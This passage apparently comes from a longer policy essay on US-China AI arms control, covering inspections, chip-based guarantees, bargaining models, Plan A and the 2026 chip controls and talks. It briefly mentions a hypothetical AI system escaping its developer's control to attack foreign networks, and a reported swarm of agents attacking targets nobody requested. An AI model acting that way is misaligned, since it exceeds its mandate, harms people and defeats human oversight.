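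Iraq after the Gulf War is their clearest case. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left and had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The two governments never found a deal both could accept, and the United States invaded in 2003.

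Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Shipyards took years to build a battleship in the open, so spies could count them without anyone's permission. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in store, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

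AI is closer to aircraft than to battleships, because the same chips run commercial products and military software. An inspector who can tell what a data centre is computing may also learn how its owner trains models. The leader would then lose its secrets, and the leak would also speed up diffusion. In Gan's steady-speed version, a 10 per cent increase in diffusion shortens the catch-up time by about 0.6 months, so careless inspection would hasten the danger it was meant to reveal.

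The exposure also adds to the cost of monitoring. If what inspectors learned harmed each state as much as the inspections themselves cost, Gan's monitoring cost would double, and the two governments could not agree even at the start. This probably understates the problem, since Coe and Vaynman treat the exposure as an advantage for the other side as well as a cost.

The trade-off can ease. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access. The Americans devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had also concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals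 more than weaken the country.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could inspect for both sides, and that better sensors could reduce the need for inspectors. They also expect open societies to find agreement easier, because their rivals already know much about them. This counts against an agreement between the United States and China, whose government is far more secretive. Uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

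How many secrets an inspection exposes depends partly on where governments build their AI data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building them away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. A government that expects to want an agreement later could do this now with little burden on its own programme.

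### Guarantees built into chips

Engineers may be able to do for AI what the sensor did for missiles. *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small security processor to each AI chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could, for example, certify that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the data, code or model. It could also block forbidden work.

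The two governments would have to trust the processor, and each might suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it jointly, or using two processors, one from each bloc, that must agree before the chip will run. They also suggest that inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices.

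They use a simple model of such an agreement between two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a state that cheats first would win with probability q, and a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, the expected value of cheating is W × (1 − d) × q. With W at 1.5 and d at 10 per cent, a state complies unless q is above 74 per cent. Quick detection keeps q near one half, so they think the agreement could be stable.

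The conclusion is sensitive to W, the value of winning. If winning is worth 2, cheating is worthwhile when q is above 56 per cent, unless the chance of catastrophe is also higher. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed. If losing is therefore worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in their main example falls from 74 to 61 per cent, because a failed attempt to win is less bad.

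The same model also applies to a leader deciding whether to join. If the leader expects to win an open race 80 per cent of the time and W is 1.5, it will prefer the agreement only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 17 per cent. Aarne and Petrie note that the follower could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

Aarne and Petrie compare chips that only report what they do with chips that enforce the rules themselves. Enforcement would stop any government from suddenly abandoning the agreement. But if one state secretly found a way around the restrictions, the other would need time to remove them from its own chips. In Gan's model, each month of this delay makes the last date of the pause about four months earlier. Chips that only report would let both sides respond at once, which Aarne and Petrie think would usually make the agreement more stable. With these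 chips, though, the agreement could also collapse very suddenly, with both countries starting to use large stocks of unrestricted chips for the most dangerous work on the same day.

None of this helps with chips already made without the processor. Aarne and Petrie propose registering them and recalling some for refitting, and accept that a few would escape. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the methods for checking large-scale AI work as nascent, and notes that finding a data centre does not show what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that governments would depend on low-tech methods if they wanted an agreement soon. They would then have to let people into their data centres before they had chips that could verify what the centres were used for.

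## Terms for an agreement between a leader and a follower

Before inspectors can check whether two governments are keeping an agreement, the governments have to settle what it allows each of them to do. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China in AI and would stay six months ahead if both kept racing. The table shows how six kinds of terms would affect that lead. Real proposals combine several of them.

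| Term | What happens to the lead | Who gains relative to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stays at six months | Whichever side would have lost ground in the race |
| Equal ceilings | Shrinks, perhaps to nothing within about a year | The follower |
| Pause with a fixed end date | Stays the same until the restart, after which the gap in capability may grow | Usually the leader |
| Compensation | Depends on whether the leader pays in money, chips or know-how | The follower |
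| Pledges and restraint by the leader | Stays the same or shrinks a little | The follower, if it believes them |
| Exit terms | Depends on who can restart faster | Usually the leader |

### A freeze that keeps the gap

If both sides stop, each gives up the same thing and the gap between them doesn't change. Whether either side gains on the other depends on how it expected the gap to change without a freeze. A leader that expected its lead to shrink to three months gains in relative terms, and so does a follower that expected the lead to grow to nine. If both expected the same change, only one of them can gain, and the other will sign only because it values the added safety.

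The follower's main objection is that a freeze would make a temporary disadvantage permanent. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks that Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as "technologically enforced containment". China may also expect to catch up. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of one such proposal, notes that China already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and doubts that its leaders would accept a very intrusive agreement just to avoid falling behind in AI. A contributor to the proposal replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. A follower that expects the gap to widen has more reason to sign, since staying six months behind is better than being defeated.

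The leader objects that an agreement would make it give up the chance of a larger lead while other countries kept working. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States and China both paused, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years, so it calls for limits that cover everyone. But it estimates that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would draw level in only about six months. A leader that wants to stop would therefore give up much less of its lead in a mutual freeze than by stopping alone.

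### Equal ceilings

A ceiling sets the same limit for both sides, but it eliminates the leader's lead if it is set at the leader's current level. The leader stops immediately, while the follower continues until it catches up, which would take about 12 months in Gan's model.

How much it gains depends on what the ceiling limits. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to delay superintelligence until it is safe, for decades if necessary. Their draft agreement caps training runs at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It also bans any group of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both near the frontier in 2025, used four to five times the permitted number of operations. Neither country could train a model on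 that scale again, though both could keep using the models they had.

On the first day, the American models would still be better, but the United States could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train stronger ones. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. China would also gain equal power over the agreement. The two countries would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, because a small group can change the rules quickly, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under the threat of sanctions.

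A limit on computing power would not stop progress by itself. The computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by about two thirds each year, so after two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Countries would compete on algorithms instead, where the United States is also ahead. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research on more capable general AI, which would affect thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. Their draft would prevent the leader from extending its lead through either chips or research.

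Under Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the leader would give up only its lead in ideas. The group published the plan in July 2026 as a recommendation for delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, explains that the United States and China would raise a single ceiling on AI capability together and at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

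Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, but not the trained parameters. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that this would give up the American lead in algorithms and was "a serious concession to China". In return, the deal would lock in some of the American advantage in computing power.

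An American government could object that it would give its rival the results of years of expensive work. Anthropic has argued that America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage, and to decide "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Anthropic is a leading developer and would lose commercially from the disclosure that Plan A requires. Kokotajlo replies that openness would expose dangerous training practices and reduce the fear that might push a rival into war. It would also weaken the motive to race, because no company could keep a discovery to itself.

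Friedman argues that China might refuse an agreement even if its leaders understood the dangers perfectly well, because they could prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a system that exposed sensitive research and constrained their armed forces. Astral Codex Ten counters that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. This argument depends on the claim that China is losing.

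Equal AI would not guarantee equal power either. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American and Chinese economies start level, but America's grows at 150 per cent a year and China's at 100 per cent, so America's is about nine times larger after ten years. Plan A therefore also limits the production of robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, says this would probably be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious fair way to divide the permits. A limit based on existing robots would favour China, which installs them much faster than the United States. A limit based on population would reduce China's advantage but still allow it about four times as many robots as the United States.

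### Holding out for better terms

The leader prefers a freeze and the follower prefers equal ceilings, but both may prefer either deal to a race. In a 1998 article on bargaining and enforcement, Fearon showed why this can cause a long deadlock. In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. Each can end the bargaining at any time by accepting the other's preferred deal.

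Suppose that two states each value a year under their preferred deal at 1, a year under the other's deal at 0, and a year without an agreement at −5. If both discount the future by 10 per cent a year, getting the preferred deal is worth 1/0.1, or 10. Each year of waiting loses 5, so holding out is worthwhile only if the other side gives way at a rate of at least 0.5 a year. When each side gives way at exactly this rate, neither does better by conceding at once, and one of them concedes after a year on average.

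If they discount the future by only 5 per cent, the better deal is worth 20, the rate falls to 0.25 and the average delay doubles to two years. A longer future makes an agreement easier to enforce, as neoliberals said, but it also gives each side more to gain by waiting for better terms. Fearon also found that when the benefits of cooperation last for a fixed time, longer agreements take longer to settle.

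The delay is not inevitable, since the model has other solutions in which one side concedes sooner, and states can usually find compromises between the two deals. Fearon notes that it is theoretically unclear whether compromise offers would remove the delay. But even one year of talks on AI would be twice as long as the lead under discussion. Fearon also found that when neither side knows how much delay hurts the other, the side that suffers less holds out longer and is more likely to get the deal it prefers. A leader that feels safe while it races therefore has an advantage in the talks, but loses it if the follower starts to catch up.

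Bargaining over terms can look much like concern about relative gains, because in both cases the two sides argue over who stays ahead. Fearon distinguishes them by whether any division would be acceptable to both sides. Suppose the leader would accept a lead as short as two months and the follower would tolerate one as long as four. Any lead from two to four months would suit both, and they would only have to agree on its length. But if fear of how the other would use its strength made the leader insist on at least six months and the follower on at most three, no lead would be acceptable to both. Fearon treats this second case as a commitment problem rather than a bargaining problem.

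The two problems also need different remedies. A firm deadline helps with bargaining. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the main concessions came in May 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, governments let such deadlines pass three times while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way over farm subsidies. Inspection or a guarantee against later attack might help a government that fears its rival's future strength, but a deadline would not.

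When a leader and a follower both fear a catastrophe, more deals are acceptable to them, but they also have more to argue about. Suppose the leader expects 80 per cent of the control after a race and the follower expects 20. With the values in Gan's model, the smallest shares they would accept under a pause leave 72 percentage points to bargain over if racing is much riskier than pausing, but only 34 if it adds no risk. A higher risk also makes each month without a deal more dangerous, which should push them to settle sooner.

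### A pause with a dated restart

A short agreement gives each side less to gain by holding out for better terms, and gives a partner less time to turn an advantage into strength. Finke (2026) suggests in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a pause could expire on a fixed date, when members would meet and vote on whether to extend it. Nobody could dispute whether the date had arrived, and other treaties have worked this way.

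The follower can fall further behind in capability after the restart. Suppose that, in the steady-speed version of Gan's model, both sides quadruple their chips during a year's pause, which doubles the speed of research. The leader then gains 33.3 points a month instead of 16.7, and the follower gains 6.8 instead of 3.4 from its own research, but copying does not speed up in the same way. The gap grows from 100 points to about 155 after six months and settles at 200, which is still six months of the leader's progress at the new speed.

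A follower could object that an equal pause would leave it further behind, and ask for a limit on new chips as well. A leader would worry about the date the pause ends. Finke warns that companies confident of a restart would use the last months to prepare for it, so the agreement might have to cover preparations too. Preparations are harder to detect than a large training run, and a follower that conceals them could restart ahead of schedule.

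Both sides might regret having stockpiled so many chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if scarce computing power would otherwise have kept AI development slow, a pause that ended badly could cause a sudden acceleration. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that the danger depends less on speed than on how well people understand AI when the acceleration begins, and that the pause should improve that understanding.

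The length of the pause matters for the same reason. Scher and colleagues think that five years might not be enough to make superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project prefers about a decade, partly because agreements tend to collapse and partly because a country might hide some chips. It thinks inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of them, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

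### Compensation

A leader that wants a freeze can compensate the follower for accepting it, but some forms of compensation shrink the lead that the freeze was meant to preserve. Money or access to AI services makes the follower richer without teaching it how to build better models. Chips and know-how shrink the lead, because chips speed up the follower's research and know-how helps it copy the leader's work faster.

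The steady-speed figures give a rough idea of the difference in a race. Quadrupling the follower's chips doubles its own research speed, which would cut the lead from six months to about four and a half. Doubling its copying speed would cut the lead to three months. If Gan's assumption about how much of the follower's progress comes from copying is roughly right, the United States would give up less of its lead by selling China chips than by publishing its methods. Plan A does the reverse because its designers want the world to be able to check how companies train AI.

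The Carnegie Endowment (2026) discusses a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would relax its export controls on advanced AI chips in return for commitments on safety. The United States would struggle to take the chips back if China bought them, built data centres and then stopped complying. It could reduce this risk by releasing a small batch of chips after each successful inspection, an approach similar to the reversible concessions that Friedman recommends. Access to American AI over the internet would be even easier to withdraw.

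The leader's ability to withdraw a service reassures the leader but worries the follower. China could not rely on a service that Washington might switch off in a crisis, and its government treats technological self-reliance as a matter of security. It might prefer a smaller benefit that it could keep. The follower can also make concessions to the leader, as China would in Plan A by accepting a lasting American advantage in computing power. Kokotajlo says the project has no strong view on the final balance, and expects the two governments to add and remove concessions until both can accept the result.

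Payments to other countries raise fewer of these difficulties, because neither rival fears those countries much. Plan A offers them data centres on their own territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth that AI creates, mainly to keep them from building competing projects or helping one side to cheat.

### Pledges and visible restraint by the leader

The leader could instead keep its lead and try to make it less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. The paper's main concern is preventive war, but a follower that believed such an assurance would also have less reason to refuse an agreement that left it behind.

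An agreement between a leader and a follower may face two obstacles. First, AI might change how much a promise is worth. A government that expected to gain 100 from dominating its rival and lose only 20 by breaking a public promise would gladly make the promise, then break it once it was strong enough. Second, governments change, so even an honest promise from today's president may not bind the next one. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could punish the United States only if they were still strong enough.

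For these reasons, Patell and Guest put more hope in measures that change what the United States would gain from aggression or what it could do. They call measures of the second kind foreclosure guarantees. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, building limits into hardware, and changing the procedures officials must follow to use AI or go to war. They admit that the strongest measures depend on technology that does not exist, and that the sacrifices needed to make a promise credible might be politically unacceptable.

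Reassurance may be easier when the rival is uncertain whether AI will bring a decisive advantage and who would get it. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 10 by attacking first, and an attack would certainly work. China would then attack if it put the chance of domination above 10 per cent. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get one, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against China, the combined chance is 15 per cent, so it attacks. If reassurance lowers the chance of hostile use to 30 per cent, the combined chance falls to 9 per cent and China does not attack. If China were certain that AI would bring a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it, the United States would have to lower the chance of hostile use from 50 per cent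 to below 10.

American critics may call such promises a gift to an adversary. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would be protecting itself from a war it could win only with heavy losses. China's strongest objection is that no promise by a dominant power can last. But the promise may only need to last until China catches up or gains some other protection, which could be fairly soon if the lead is six months.

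The leader can also slow down before it has a deal. Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since most Chinese progress follows American progress. In the steady-speed figures, a leader that halved its speed would slow the follower to the same pace and keep a lead of about four and a half months. Because the leader gives something up by slowing down, this step would be stronger evidence to China than a promise. Fearon expects states to sign vague commitments for other political reasons when they think no real agreement is enforceable, so a joint declaration is weak evidence that either side will hold back.

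### Leaving the agreement

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself estimates that Plan A would have about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being badly damaged within ten years. Both governments would therefore judge the plan partly by the position each would be in after a collapse.

Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that they mostly say how a single state may leave, and that none sets out exact conditions for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, after which an organisation created at the start would specify when development could safely resume. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if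 a country outside the agreement suddenly started building one.

Notice protects the leader more than the follower. If the follower announces its exit, the leader has four months before the follower may resume. On Gan's figures, the leader would then have another 12 months before being overtaken if the exit came at the start of a pause, or 5.7 months if it came after two years. If the leader announces its exit, the follower gets four months to prepare for a race it will start from behind. Notice protects neither state against cheating, because a state that meant to cheat would not give it.

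The leader and the follower may also disagree about when to lift the limits. Scher and colleagues first want several years of success in making AI follow human intentions, expert agreement on the methods, and strong controls on misuse. Finke suggests that a council of experts could judge such progress, but warns that companies would try to pass the test without reducing the danger, and that others might try to keep the limits longer than needed. A follower that was still gaining ground would have a motive to call AI unsafe to keep the limits in place, while a leader that wanted to resume development would have a motive to call it safe. If lifting the limits required both sides' consent, either could block it.

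Plan A tries to make collapse unattractive for everyone. If the deal ended, the two sides would destroy the data centres built under it and return to roughly the computing power they had before. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's chips, or the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. After a collapse, the United States would recover its advantage in chips, but it could not take back its largest concession, the published algorithms that China had learned.

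*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the threat could serve purposes unrelated to AI safety. A country that depended less on chips might start the destruction because its rival would suffer more. Experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, so there would be no warning as clear as a missile launch. The proposal has no procedure for settling such disputes before somebody uses the switches. A contributor to Plan A accepted that better rules might be possible, but thought openness and mutual vulnerability would still be safer than an unrestricted race.

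Friedman would begin instead with narrow obligations, limited inspections, outside arbitration and withdrawal periods. Each government would then lose less if the other left, but the agreement would also do less to slow the race. Even without a right to withdraw, a state could sometimes leave. Finke notes that the law of treaties allows this after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and thinks that the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as one.

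## What Washington and Beijing have accepted and refused

Governments seldom say how much they mind a rival's gain, but their choices can show roughly how much. Suppose selling its best chips to China is worth 2 to the United States and 6 to China. In Grieco's formula, where k is a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, the United States values the sale at 2 − 4k, so it sells if k is below 0.5 and refuses if k is higher. If selling a weaker chip is still worth 2 to the United States but only 3 to China, the United States values that sale at 2 − k and sells if k is below 2. A government with a k of 1 would therefore refuse to sell its best chips but sell weaker ones.

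Nobody can measure profit and computing power on one scale, so nobody can calculate k from real decisions. But chip controls are better evidence of k than most treaty talks, because a government that blocks a sale reduces its own companies' income and gets nothing from China in return.

### From a fixed margin to the largest possible lead

In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, changed the stated aim of American export controls. He described the old policy as a "sliding scale", under which the United States had to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

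Suppose that American chips are three generations ahead and a sale would cut the lead to two. A government that wants a two-generation lead can take the money without losing anything it cares about, but one that wants the largest possible lead loses a generation. The old aim of a fixed lead resembles that of Grieco's defensive positionalists, who fear being overtaken. The new aim of the largest possible lead resembles the formula, which also rewards every extra point of a lead.

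Sullivan justified the change on military grounds, consistent with Powell's argument. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and said that advances in computing were already helping to modernise armed forces. He also said that American and allied controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. Controls could therefore weaken a rival's forces on the battlefield over time, as well as prevent it from gaining. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them.

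### Selling older chips again

The Trump administration partly returned to the sliding scale. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. That summer it allowed the sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25 per cent. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits, so American companies would stay a generation or two ahead.

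The government's share came out of Nvidia's revenue. Unless Nvidia charged Chinese customers more, the payment only transferred money from an American company to the American government and did not narrow the gap between the two countries' gains. It looks like compensation for China's gain, which may have made the sales easier to defend at home.

Supporters of the sales argue that the income pays for American research and that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's software have less reason to help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, develop an alternative. Opponents argue that China will use the chips to catch up and build its own industry anyway. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US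 and China in 2028* says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that export controls have defended it.

The two camps disagree mostly about what China gains from a sale, and much less about how much that gain matters. An official who believes a sale keeps China dependent and one who believes it strengthens China could be equally concerned about relative gains (have the same k) and still vote differently. A change in policy may therefore reflect a new forecast or a new official, while the government's concern about China stays the same.

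Officials within one administration also disagreed. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. At the same time, others in Washington were asking for tighter controls. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that Anthropic wanted them because Chinese companies were closing the gap by distilling American models without permission.

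### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could still rent them. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, might buy the chips legally and let a Chinese developer train a model on them over the internet. In mid-November 2026 the United States moved to stop this with a rule on remote access.

The rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. The American government judged that chips sent to these five countries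 were unusually likely to end up elsewhere.

The rule took effect on 19 November, without the usual period for public comment. Its stated purpose is to hinder companies from these countries in using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. This purpose covers commercial models as well as military ones, so the government was trying to hold back China's general progress in AI.

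In 2026 the United States licensed sales of the H200 and then moved against rentals, although a government worried about lasting gains might be expected to restrict sales first, since rented chips are easier to take back. One reason may be that companies could rent newer chips than they were allowed to buy. Another may be the political scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned days earlier after reports of affairs, including one with an associate at the Chinese company Megaspeed. Johnson writes that this associate reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals between the two companies and that some of the chips may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rental rule the first policy response to the scandal.

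Congress was also likely to ask questions. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of claiming to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China could exploit.

Nvidia has since stopped shipping this generation of chips to China, though it has permission to sell them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the chips there in the third quarter, about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Xinhua reported in November. At this level of sales, refusing China would cost the United States little, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a high k. The loss would be much larger if China would otherwise have bought freely for years.

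### How China has responded

Beijing has also turned down short-term gains. In 2025 its regulators questioned the security of Nvidia's H20 chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, although many of them wanted more computing power.

China had two reasons to refuse American chips that had little to do with how much Nvidia earned. The United States had just shown that it could cut off the supply, so depending on those chips would have let Washington threaten China later. Grieco describes this kind of danger, in which a partner can do harm without military force. The refusal also gave customers to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which would have lobbied for it whatever the strategic reasoning.

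In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, though foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

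The draft protects know-how by distinguishing between selling a service and handing over the means of providing it, as American developers also do. Anthropic goes further and refuses access to companies majority-owned by entities in China, wherever they operate.

The lenient treatment of open models is harder to reconcile with strong concern about relative gains, since the United States can copy them too. But China is behind, so the United States has less to learn from Chinese models than China has to learn from American ones. Open releases also win users abroad and take business from American companies. A follower that cared a great deal about the gap could therefore favour openness. If China took the lead, its government might change its mind, and the draft gives it a legal means to end the lenient treatment.

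### What the talks produced

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

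The Chinese account had a different emphasis. According to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, the two leaders agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse of AI and said that their countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". That phrase fits American chip controls better than anything China was doing, so it also puts pressure on Washington to relax them.

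They spoke again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

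| What the two sides agreed or described | Form | Likely effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet and Chinese account | None |
| A channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet | None, unless a warning reveals how capable a system is |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's remarks | Unknown, because Trump named none |
| AI under human control | Chinese account | None, because it limits no system |
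| People involved in military decisions | Bessent's remarks | Small, and hard to check |

None of these items requires either country to train a smaller model, install fewer chips or publish a method. Governments could accept all of them whether they cared intensely about relative gains or only about their own, so the talks reveal little about k, the weight each government gives to relative gains. They do show that both governments think some AI dangers are worth discussing with a rival, which neither would need to do if it regarded the other's losses as its own gains.

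The incident channel could still matter later. If a Chinese AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking networks abroad, Washington might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate unless Beijing warned it. But a warning would also reveal that China had a system capable of the attack, so Beijing might wait too long to call if it feared revealing its progress. The two sides would have to define in advance which incidents require a warning, so that neither government could decide for itself whether or when to call.

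Washington tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting (Outlook India, *US-China AI Chip War*, 2026). BIS (2026) published the rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also led the preparations for the incident channel. Because the Treasury worked on both policies, the contrast between them is less likely to have come only from poor communication between officials. The administration was willing to co-operate on an incident channel that would not change the US lead, while restricting chip exports that could shrink it.

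The new controls may also have been timed to press China into a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual slowdown. Washington could use the controls this way by offering to lift them, but nothing public suggests that it has made this offer, and the stated purpose of the rule is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, whatever China agrees to.

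### Slowing down without giving up the lead

Anthropic has tried to show that a company can slow down a little before there is any agreement. Its chief executive first set out the argument in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had recently attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

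Amodei's plan had three steps, which could come in any order: companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democracies would co-ordinate on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to co-ordinate with authoritarian ones. He promised that pacing AI development would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Critics doubted this, and *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) adopted Trump's argument about winning the race.

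*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei again wanted the United States to seek co-ordination with China while keeping its export controls. The essay also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

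Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, writing that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead. But Anthropic kept doing research and improving its existing models during the delay, so it lost much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

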